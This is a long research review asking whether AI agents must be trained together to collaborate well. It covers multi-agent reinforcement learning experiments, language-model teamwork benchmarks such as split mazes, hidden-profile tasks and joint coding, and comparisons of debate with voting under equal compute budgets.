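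They then tested the agents with 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent. The agents that had trained with the human model scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for the person to deliver the soup from it while the person filled the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents acted as if everyone would move in the same direction around the ring, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Agents trained with the human model sometimes kept to their own route and sometimes followed the person's.

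In this experiment, agents trained with a frozen partner learned more about working with people than agents trained with partners that were also learning. This counts against Yuan and colleagues' strict view that all the agents must learn at once. It does not fully refute that view, because Carroll and colleagues began the frozen-partner training with self-play and moved gradually to the human model.

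Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation, that the human model may simply have exposed the learner to more situations because it behaved more erratically than a trained agent. They thought this unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that unfamiliar situations explain much of the trouble agents have with strangers in this game. They trained agents by self-play, except that each game began from a position that had come up when agents from separate runs played together. Although no agent trained with a stranger, the average score between strangers rose from 138 to 193 in one kitchen and from 59 to 140 in another. In the first kitchen, the gap between training partners and strangers fell from 61 points to 8.

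Gessler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game like the lamp game, except that every signal reveals the answer to anyone who can read it. Agents don't need a convention to play it, but those trained by self-play still fail with strangers because they have seen only the signals their own partner uses. A poor score with strangers can therefore come from clashing conventions or from lack of practice, which need different remedies.

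Carroll and colleagues had suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, hoping it would have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Their agents trained only with copies of themselves (self-play), but coordinated with new partners better than agents that had trained with a varied population in one kitchen. When paired with people, the self-play agents scored higher than the population-trained agents, and participants rated them as better partners than every other type of agent. Self-play can thus produce general habits of cooperation when the tasks vary enough.

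### Learning from experts

Of these early studies, *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to comparing training with others to training alone. Its agents move around a grid with three identical-looking goals that must be visited in a hidden order. The first goal reached always earns 1 point. Each later goal earns 1 point if reached in the right order and loses 1.5 if not. Some agents trained alone, while others shared the grid with experts at the task. The experts gained nothing from teaching, and the learners' rewards did not depend on the experts' rewards.

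Every agent that trained alone learned to stop after one goal, which avoids all penalties and earns exactly 1 point. Agents that used the same standard learning method alongside experts got stuck in the same way. The researchers explain this with a harder case, a game in which only the final goal gives a reward. Standard methods multiply each update by the reward that followed. If an agent watches an expert open a door but earns no reward itself, the method multiplies its update by zero, and the agent learns nothing from what it saw.

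Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained agents to predict what they would see next. When an expert moved unexpectedly, the agent could learn from its prediction error even if it had earned no reward. Most agents trained this way alongside experts eventually outscored them, although some training runs failed completely. The successful agents waited while an expert found the order by trial and error, then followed it and avoided the penalties. Agents that trained alone with the same prediction task still failed, so the experts made a difference.

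The agents could also learn from new experts in unfamiliar environments. The researchers tested them, without further training, in a version with four goals and in two larger layouts with walls. They did better there than agents trained alone and agents trained to imitate experts. In two of the three environments, they also beat the experts they had originally learned from.

The agents' ability to solve the task alone depended on how often they had practised alone. One agent could solve it by itself early in training, but after about 500,000 games with experts it followed them well and no longer explored when they were absent. The researchers then continued training this agent with 75% of its games solo. It kept the ability to follow experts and did better alone than agents that had only ever trained alone.

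This is a case of spillover, but it rests on one training run and a weak comparison. The agents trained alone faced the full penalty from the start. Ndousse and colleagues report that agents can learn to perform well under the full penalty if the penalty starts low and rises gradually. So an agent can find the order without an expert to follow, and an agent trained alone on that schedule would have been a fairer comparison. But an agent can hardly learn the habit of watching and following with nobody there to follow.

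### From exploitation to cooperation

In all these experiments, agents either shared a goal or belonged to fixed opposing sides. Agents with partly conflicting interests are harder to train, because learners that each maximise their own reward often learn to exploit one another. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found conditions under which such agents learned to cooperate.

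They used the prisoner's dilemma, repeated for 100 rounds with the same partner. In each round, both players choose at once whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 for each | −1 for the agent, 2 for the partner |
| **Agent defects** | 2 for the agent, −1 for the partner | 0 for each |

Defecting pays more in any single round, but two players that always defect earn nothing.

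The learners were sequence models, networks that read the whole game so far before choosing a move. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner was not told which kind of partner it had.

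The researchers used two training methods. One was a standard algorithm called A2C. In the other, their own Predictive Policy Improvement, the network first learns to predict whole games, including its own moves. Before each move it simulates 15 rounds ahead to estimate the value Q of each action, then chooses according to

π(action) ∝ p(action) × exp(βQ)

where p is the probability the network predicts for that action and β is 0.01. If cooperating promises 10 more points than defecting, the odds of cooperating rise by about 10%. The network then retrains on the resulting games, so these small shifts add up. With both methods, learners in the mixed pool ended up cooperating with each other.

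To find out why, Weis and colleagues recreated the process one step at a time. They first trained a learner against fixed strategies only. The learner had to work out which strategy it was facing, because defecting earns the most reward against a partner that always cooperates, while cooperating earns the most against one that reciprocates. After training, it could identify its partner's strategy within a single game, with no change to its weights, and then play the best response. This ability to adapt to earlier events in an episode is called in-context learning.

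Next they froze that learner and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding the partner just enough that giving in is its best option. Suppose an extorter always defects after its partner has defected, and cooperates 70% of the time after its partner has cooperated. A partner that keeps cooperating averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points a round, more than it can get any other way. The extorter averages 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Extortion works only on a partner that adapts, so the skill the frozen learner had gained in the first step also made it vulnerable.

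Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Within each game, both pressured the other to cooperate and adapted to the other's pressure, so both cooperated more. Training then reinforced this change from one game to the next. In the mixed pool, all of these steps happen together, and the fixed strategies keep the learners adaptable because the learners still have to work out who their partner is.

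Two further experiments removed parts of this setup. In one, learners trained only against another learner. In the other, they kept the mixed pool, but before each game they received either a description of their opponent's fixed strategy or a marker showing that the opponent was another learner. Both experiments ended in mutual defection. Co-training alone did not produce cooperation, and neither did a varied set of partners when agents were told which kind they faced.

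The results differ for two abilities that the claim about joint training tends to combine. Learners learned to adjust to a partner by training only with fixed strategies, so that ability does not need the simultaneous learning that Yuan and colleagues say is required. Self-interested learners cooperated with each other only when both were learning, although nobody tested whether training them in turns, with one always frozen, would also have worked. Cooperation was less stable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed.

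### What carries over to language models

The agents in this study were small recurrent networks with 128 units, trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, although VentureBeat described them as large language models. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce the effect in language models with ordinary algorithms such as GRPO, by varying the other players' instructions, fine-tuning or policies. This is reasonable because language models already adapt in context, but the experiments did not test it.

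Experiments with agents trained from scratch show what interaction can produce without prior knowledge, but not whether a model that has learned from human writing needs the same interaction. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) provide a direct comparison in some of the same games in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They asked language models with frozen weights to write programs that would play well with programs they had never played with before. Each model could test its drafts only against themselves, and separate runs shared nothing.

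The game OvercookedV2 hides information from the players so that varied practice alone is not enough to coordinate with strangers. When programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra played together in its six kitchens, they averaged between 137 and 211 points, depending on the kitchen. The best of four methods that train from scratch averaged between 6 and 112. Two kitchens require partners to form a convention during play, and the programs did well in those too. These models needed no joint training on the game to coordinate with strangers, although their makers may have included multi-agent tasks in earlier training.

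Shared knowledge probably explains part of why the models' programs work well together. Models trained on similar text may write programs that follow the same conventions. Chirra and colleagues did not separate this effect from skill at coordinating. Memory of the published kitchens is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of them and the models' programs also worked well together in two new kitchens.

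At Hanabi, agents trained from scratch still scored higher than programs written by Claude Fable 5.1. Agents from separate runs of the best training method averaged 24.4 points when they played together, while Claude's programs averaged 19.5. But Claude's programs did better when paired with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. They scored 14.9 without a description of those conventions and 20.3 with one, while the best agents trained from scratch scored 5.6. The researchers then trained new agents by self-play and also rewarded them for matching the moves of a program written by a language model. These agents scored about 24 with one another and about 22 with the bot. Here joint training added skill, and the language model's knowledge helped the agents learn conventions that people use.

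A model that has learned how people cooperate may not cooperate itself once its partner can respond. *Coopshift* (2026) compared language models trained only on example answers with later versions also trained on preferences and rewards. In three games about shared resources and volunteering, the later versions cooperated more than the earlier ones in a single decision but less in repeated play. In some of the other games, the direction of the effect varied between model families, whose developers had used different training recipes.

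## How well separately trained models collaborate

If agents can learn to collaborate only by training together, models trained one at a time should do well alone and badly in groups. Researchers have tested this by giving the same language models the same work alone and in groups. These tests involve no training, so they can show that something goes wrong when models work together, but not that joint training would fix it. They also depend on the models having been trained separately, which outsiders can rarely check.

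### Mazes split between two copies

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes drawn in text. Two copies of a model each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The copies had to agree on every move before making it. Nobody told them how to describe squares or directions.

The score gives credit for partial progress:

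score = (a − b) ÷ a

Here a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance left to the goal from the last valid position. A pair that gets six steps along an eight-step route scores 0.75.

A low score could mean that a model is bad at mazes. The researchers therefore also gave a single model the complete map and, in a separate test, both half-maps. The test with both half-maps is the better control, because it includes the work of fitting the halves together. About a third of the models did clearly worse with two half-maps than with one full map. Nearly all of them lost more ground when each half went to a different copy. These are some of the results for pairs:

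| Model paired with a copy of itself | Average score | Mazes fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

One conversation between two copies of Grok-3 shows how a pair can fail when they write positions in different orders. The square to the right of the start was clear, and the square below it was a wall. The first copy wrote the row first, so it called the clear square (1, 2) and proposed moving there. The second copy wrote the column first, so it reported the wall it saw below the start as (1, 2) and suggested moving down to (2, 1) instead. Although its own map showed (1, 2) as clear, the first copy agreed to move down, into the wall. The start and the goal, at (1, 1) and (5, 5), read the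 same in either order, so neither copy had an early sign of the mix-up.

A sentence stating the order of the coordinates would have prevented this. The stronger model, o3, tended to begin by explaining its numbering, writing out its whole map and asking for the squares it could not see. GPT-4.1-mini explained a few symbols and asked what its partner saw near the start. Across 53 pairings of models, agents that established a common picture of the maze more thoroughly tended to score better (a correlation of 0.69). The correlation remained when Davidson and colleagues controlled for the strength of the models, though they warn against treating it as causal.

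Distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model, did especially badly. When paired with a copy of itself, GPT-5-nano scored 0.38, far below GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36, far below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Davidson and colleagues suspect that distillation loses some of the ability to collaborate. They point to Grok-3-mini, which its developer reportedly trained without distillation and which far outscored the larger Grok-3. But distilled models are also smaller than their originals, and one exception is not enough to separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

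The researchers also found that a single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 wrote the first message to a weaker model, and a second copy of the weaker model then replaced o3. o3 had seen only half the maze, so it could not have passed on a solution. Bringing o3 in later helped less, because it tended to copy the style of the conversation it joined. When o3 and GPT-4.1-mini worked together throughout, they averaged 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second.

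Davidson and colleagues conclude that developers must design in collaborative ability from the start because it "cannot be patched on", a phrase they take from the computer scientist Barbara Grosz. However, their own repair is a kind of patch. GPT-4.1-mini could follow a good scheme for describing the maze but failed to propose one.

Some details of the test may also have widened the gap. The instructions told every agent to hurry because the game was timed, which may have discouraged careful opening messages. A model working alone could review its route before submitting it, while a pair's moves became final as soon as both agreed. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore the maze separately. The rules did not clearly forbid this, but the scoring program could not handle it, so the model's score is probably too low.

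### Facts that only one member knows

In a hidden-profile task, group members do not know that anyone else holds different facts, whereas agents in a maze know that some squares are hidden from them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks.

In one of them, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which can still be reached by a driveway. Each leader then knows one more fact:

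- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a large fire has blocked the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the village should go to North Hill. With only one of the facts, West City or East Town looks better.

Averaged over 15 models, group members chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best groups, all copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for one copy with all the facts. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups would do.

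To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues reran 18 of the tasks and made every agent state all its facts in the first round. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1, and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could reason well enough with one another's facts but had not shared them in ordinary discussion.

People also have trouble pooling what they know. On three of the tasks, people in groups of four chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, while people who had all the facts from the start chose correctly 60.4% of the time. The figures for GPT-4.1 on those tasks were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. Discussion therefore closed about 54% of the gap between pre-discussion and full-information accuracy for people, and 31% for the model. Since people leave nearly half the gap open even after a lifetime of dealing with one another, a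 poor score on this test is weak evidence that an agent has never practised with others.

The instruction to keep each message to one or two sentences may have made the task harder for the models, because it left agents little room to share facts that didn't seem important yet.

Anthropic ran its own hidden-profile test in August 2026, with 400 episodes per model and two options per episode. Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, voted for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Four agents guessing at random would produce a majority for the right option about 31% of the time, so the other models' groups did slightly better than guessing at best, and some did worse. Because Mythos 5 was so far ahead of the rest, the results look more like a jump than a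 steady rise, though Anthropic describes performance as rising with a model's intelligence.

Newer models also did better in Anthropic's test with four scouts, one of whom lies. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85% of the time, while the weakest models fell to about 62%. The test measures how well a model works out whom to believe, which is half of adjusting to partners. The scouts followed a script, so the model being tested couldn't influence them.

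### Writing code together

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a more practical test, with 652 software tasks in which two agents each add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible but involve overlapping code. Each agent works on its own copy and can message the other at any time. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

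Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as one agent working alone. Removing the messaging tool did not significantly change their success rate, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. The messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines. When the first message contained a plan, the two sets of changes conflicted 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But code that merges without conflicts can still fail. In one failed task, two agents carefully agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

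The researchers examined 50 failures to find their causes. In 42% of them, an agent had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one its partner could not check. The remaining 26% were communication breakdowns, such as a direct question that got no reply.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that single-agent training may contribute to the most common of these failures. Developers train models to require evidence for what they are told, because a user might be trying to mislead them, but an agent in CooperBench has to act on its partner's claims about code it cannot see. The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is correct, training a model alone could make it a worse teammate rather than just leave it without practice.

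The comparison with a lone agent is not quite fair to the pairs, because only the lone agent can run its finished code with both features in place and fix what breaks. A pair's code is merged only after both agents have stopped, and human programmers would also struggle under that rule.

In *Relic* (2026), a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent succeeded on 26 of 47 CooperBench tasks. Two agents succeeded on 13 under the benchmark's own arrangement and on 28 when organised by the Relic system. In both arrangements, each agent had one feature to build and there was no leader. The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to show that the pair was better than the lone agent. The rise from 13 to 28 shows that the same model can do much worse in a team than alone, or about as well, depending on how the team is set up, although the systems may also have used different amounts of computation.

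Models can do better in teams with fixed roles than alone. *TeamBench* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks alone and in teams where software enforced the roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20.0 percentage points higher in a team, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 16.7 and GPT-5.4 gained 15.6. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, rose only from 35.6% to 37.8%, and two models did worse in teams. *TeamBench* attributes the pattern to agents that are weak alone needing help with planning, and strong agents having more ways to fail in a team. Chance may explain some of it, since a model that happened to score low alone would probably improve on any second test. Still, the results don't fit the simple prediction that models do well alone and badly together.

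Larger teams usually have more trouble. On 46 CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. In HiddenBench, discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though the larger groups had different tasks. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents that plan physical actions together, reports a smaller decline, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Its agents also did better under a single controller that could see everything, and letting separate agents exchange messages closed only part of the gap. This fits the theory of decentralised control, which holds that teams do worse partly because each agent lacks some of the information. Training cannot help an agent use information it never receives.

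### Eighty agents building a game

Two agents can get by without much organisation. Anthropic tested larger groups by having between 10 and 80 agents work on a single text-based fantasy game for 12 hours. Each agent had its own computer, and they shared a forum and a code repository. The experiment used five of Anthropic's models.

One measure was the share of pull requests, or proposed changes to the common code, that the group merged into the main version. The other was code sharing, which measures how far agents worked on the same files. For each file an agent contributed to, Anthropic took the proportion that other agents had written, then averaged over files, giving more weight to those the agent had mostly written itself. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Others wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so its score is

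(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

An agent that keeps entirely to its own files scores 0.

With 80 agents, the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files and opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, but left most of them unresolved, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files and hardly worked with the others. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, merged most of its changes while its agents worked on the same files.

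Anthropic tried three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, such as programmers and play-testers, and the third made one agent chief executive. The choice made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and the wrong speed for human players, so better merging did not produce a better product. Anthropic did not report what a single agent would have built in the same time, so the experiment compares how different generations of models perform in teams but cannot show how much any of them lost by working together.

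Some of the trouble came from the agents being alike. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Copies of one model easily agree on what needs doing, which helps when they all have to choose the same option but causes problems when they should each choose a different one.

When agents did not depend on one another's work, they organised themselves quite well. Anthropic asked 45 copies of Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, giving them identical instructions and a forum for coordination. The copies built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw, though no one had assigned them roles. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent copies, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the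 group found were in code that the independent copies had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so the group was not clearly more efficient.

### Missing skills and unused skills

Every failure described so far could also have happened because the models had the skill but did not use it. Researchers call drawing out an existing ability "elicitation". If an instruction alone can elicit the skill, joint training was not needed to create it.

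In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested the effect of a very general instruction. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't send messages and don't know how many others are playing. If the target is 103, ten agents that all name the same number can't reach it, because their total is always a multiple of ten. The agents have to behave differently from one another without discussing who does what.

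Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three sets of instructions. The first explained only the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with details such as an occupation and personality. The third kept the persona and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

To measure coordination, Riedl calculated how well the guesses of any three agents in one round predicted the whole group's error in the next. The guesses predicted this error no better than chance with the first two sets of instructions but clearly better with the third, so the groups given the third set had settled into a more stable pattern. More of those groups also had agents that guessed in consistently different ways, some tending high and others low. The second and third sets both used personas, so the difference between their results comes from the instruction added in the third.

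However, the groups did not win significantly more often. A further analysis suggested that the instruction helped a little by improving coordination, but the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The instruction also could not make up for a weak model. Groups of Llama-3.1-8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low, whatever they were told. Riedl shows that a prompt can change how agents coordinate, but it is much less clear whether it makes them more successful. The study also covers only one simple game.

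HiddenBench provides better evidence on how often groups succeed. On three tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents normally succeeded 23.3% of the time. Telling the agents that others might hold different information raised this to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Urging them to cooperate made almost no difference. One agent with all the facts succeeded 73.3% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that prompts alone do not solve the problem.

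A short discussion procedure raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%, and the smaller Flash-Lite's from 4.3% to 74.3%. For two rounds, each agent states one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then sums up the evidence and the remaining doubts, and votes. The models' weights did not change, and nobody told the agents that their facts differed.

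Such a result is weaker evidence about the agents' own abilities when the procedure makes more of the decisions for them. Agents that must state every fact they have don't need to judge what to share. Under the two-round procedure they still have to choose, because an agent in the evacuation task holds eight facts and can state at most four. But the procedure also makes every agent doubt the favourite, and knowing when to do that is a large part of what a good group member contributes. Riedl's instruction leaves nearly every decision to the agents, and it had the smallest effect on results.

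Some attempts to elicit better collaboration did not work. Khatua and colleagues found that improving the prompts gave only marginal gains in CooperBench, and assigning roles did little to help Anthropic's game-building agents. These failures do not prove that the models lack the skill, because a better prompt might succeed. In some successful CooperBench runs, pairs divided the work, reserved lines of code for each partner or settled disagreements by proposing clear alternatives. They did this rarely, but without being told to. Khatua and colleagues infer that the models already have these skills but use them unreliably.

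The objection is therefore strong against the claim that joint training is necessary, at least for steps such as agreeing on coordinates, pooling facts or dividing up files, because models took all of these steps under the right conditions without being retrained. It is much weaker against the claim that joint training gives an advantage. A group that is right 80% of the time when a designer has planned its discussion, but 4% of the time when nobody has, will not be much use where there is no designer, such as in a negotiation between two companies' agents. Those agents lack the habit of noticing that a partner may know something they don't, and asking. Joint training might teach that habit, and researchers have since used training to raise HiddenBench scores, but a model might also learn it from worked examples without a partner.

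### What developers do not disclose

All the tests rest on the assumption that the models were trained alone. Outsiders can't confirm this for the strongest commercial models, because developers publish little about how they train them.

Mythos 5 scored 85% on hidden-profile tasks, but Anthropic does not say whether it trained the model alone or with other agents. If it trained the model entirely alone, the score would nearly disprove the claim that joint training is necessary for pooling information. If it trained the model with other agents, the score is what supporters of joint training would expect. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5's near-perfect maze results and Sonnet 5's results with shared files.

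Failures are just as hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 agents merged little of their code, which may be because they had never trained with other agents, but they may also have had such training and not benefited from it. Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't isolate the effect of training with other agents, because successive models usually differ in size, data and training methods all at once. Chirra and colleagues found that only the most capable models wrote programs that coordinated well with programs from unfamiliar partners. Either greater general ability or undisclosed training with partners would explain this result.

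Disclosure would help only if companies also agreed on what counts as training a model alone. Davidson and colleagues mention two recent methods that train a model to work with people by having another language model play the person. The model practices with a partner that responds to what it does, which theory suggests it needs, but a developer could reasonably say the model was trained alone.

A cleaner test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in whether their last stage of training included other agents. A company with a frontier model could run this test and publish the results. Outside researchers can run it only on models with public weights, which are usually smaller and whose earlier training they did not control.

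## What debate adds without any training

Researchers who argue for training agents together often cite studies of debate, a procedure in which models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Most of those studies don't train the models, so any improvement must come from the exchange or from the extra computation it uses.

### How a debate works

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) described the version of debate that many later researchers adopted. Several copies of one model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers as advice and writes a new answer, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds. The group's answer is usually the one most copies end up giving.

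Take an invented example. A chest holds 100 diamonds, 20 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The total is 100 + 80 + 160 = 340 gems. Three agents make three different mistakes:

- A doubles the diamonds instead of the rubies and gets 100 + 80 + 200 = 380.
- B forgets to add the diamonds and gets 80 + 160 = 240.
- C reads "20 fewer" as "20 more" and gets 100 + 120 + 240 = 460.

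In the next round, each agent finds its mistake by comparing its solution with the other two, which agree on that step. A now doubles the rubies, B counts the diamonds, and C uses 80 rubies, so all three answer 340.

Du and colleagues reported debates in which every agent was wrong at first and the group was right at the end. A vote on the first answers could not have done this, because no agent had yet given the right one. But a debate gives a model several attempts at a problem, and a model that gets it wrong once may get it right on the next attempt without any help. These extra attempts could explain such cases, which people took as evidence that interaction creates an ability no single agent has.

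### Giving one model as many attempts

The main control for debate is self-consistency, which means sampling several independent answers from one model and taking the most common. A debate with three agents and three rounds, counting the first answers as a round, uses nine model calls, so it should be compared with a vote among nine independent answers. Du and colleagues compared their debate with a vote among three.

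*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with the same prompts and a version of GPT-3.5. It used all 1,319 test questions from a set of school mathematics problems, where Du and colleagues had used 100. A single answer from the model was right 76.7% of the time.

| Responses used | Debate among three agents | Vote among independent answers |
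|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate was slightly better than a vote among three answers but 5.2 points worse than a vote among nine.

Even nine answers may be too few for a fair comparison, because debaters also have to read one another's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent answers use as many tokens as a debate with K agents and T rounds:

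KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. If the question takes 200 tokens and each answer 300, r is 0.6, and three agents debating for three rounds use about as many tokens as 16 independent answers (9 + 12 × 0.6 ≈ 16). If the agents reread all the earlier rounds each time, the total is equivalent to about 25 answers. Providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes, so a comparison by price would give a somewhat lower number.

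Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, extended the comparison to seven benchmarks, with five agents and two small models. Their voting baseline used only the agents' answers from before the debate, so it took less computation than debating. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a single agent 72.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. On simple arithmetic, Qwen agents scored 67% after five rounds of reading all of one another's answers, compared with 81% for one agent and 99% for the vote. Debate scored slightly higher than the vote on a few tests, such as medical questions.

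Using Choi and colleagues' figures, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the effect of voting from the effect of discussion. Across both models and all seven benchmarks, debate scored 4.5 points more than a single answer. Taking five answers and voting scored 7.6 points more, so the discussion itself lowered the score by about 3 points. Whether debate appears to help therefore depends on whether it is compared with a single answer or with a vote.

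### Studies with equal budgets

Researchers have since matched computation in several ways, and their results seem to conflict.

The most favourable to interaction come from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested debate and a layered method called mixture-of-agents. In this method, several copies of a model answer, each copy in the next layer reads all those answers and writes an improved one, and a single copy at the end combines the results. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions and estimated running time from the arithmetic and the memory transfers each method needs. With up to about 20 times the computation of one answer, these were the best scores:

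| Method | Best setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | – | 64.3% |
| Vote among independent answers | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Debate was 1.3 points ahead of repeated sampling, and mixture-of-agents was 2.7 points ahead. Each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so either lead could be due to chance, although Wunderlich and colleagues saw similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model. Choosing the best setting for each method also favours debate and mixture-of-agents, because they each have two settings to vary while voting has one, which gives them more chances of a lucky score.

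Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost*, tested a team in which a planner set goals, an executor acted, and a critic commented when progress stalled. All three used the same 7-billion-parameter model with frozen weights. The researchers improved the instructions by repeatedly rewriting and testing them, giving the team the same total number of model calls as a single agent.

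On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent solved seven that the team failed, so chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.80). The two had equal budgets while the researchers were improving the instructions, but in the final test the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0. Even with these extra calls, the team had no clear advantage. The search for better instructions left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and the critic never changed what the executor did. However, 134 tasks may be too few to detect an advantage of several percentage points.

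Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning, leaving out the question and the final answer. They used four models and two sets of questions that require several facts to be combined. Besides debate, they tested a relay, in which a planner splits the question into steps, a series of workers handles one step each, and a last agent writes the answer. These are the average scores:

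| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Relay | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team could reason usefully. From 500 tokens upward, the single agent did as well as the teams or better, on average. The gap between the single agent and debate nearly disappeared at the largest budgets, so the results are stronger evidence against the relay than against debate.

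Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on the harder set of questions, where debate beat the ordinary single agent by 3 to 5 points at every budget of 500 tokens or more. This may be partly because Gemini models working alone stopped well short of the maximum each budget allowed. In one analysis of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent wrote about half as much visible reasoning as the relay. Tran and Kiela therefore also tested a single agent told to consider different interpretations of the question before answering. With that instruction, the single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent trailed debate by at most 3 points and matched it at one budget.

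### An attempt to reconcile the results

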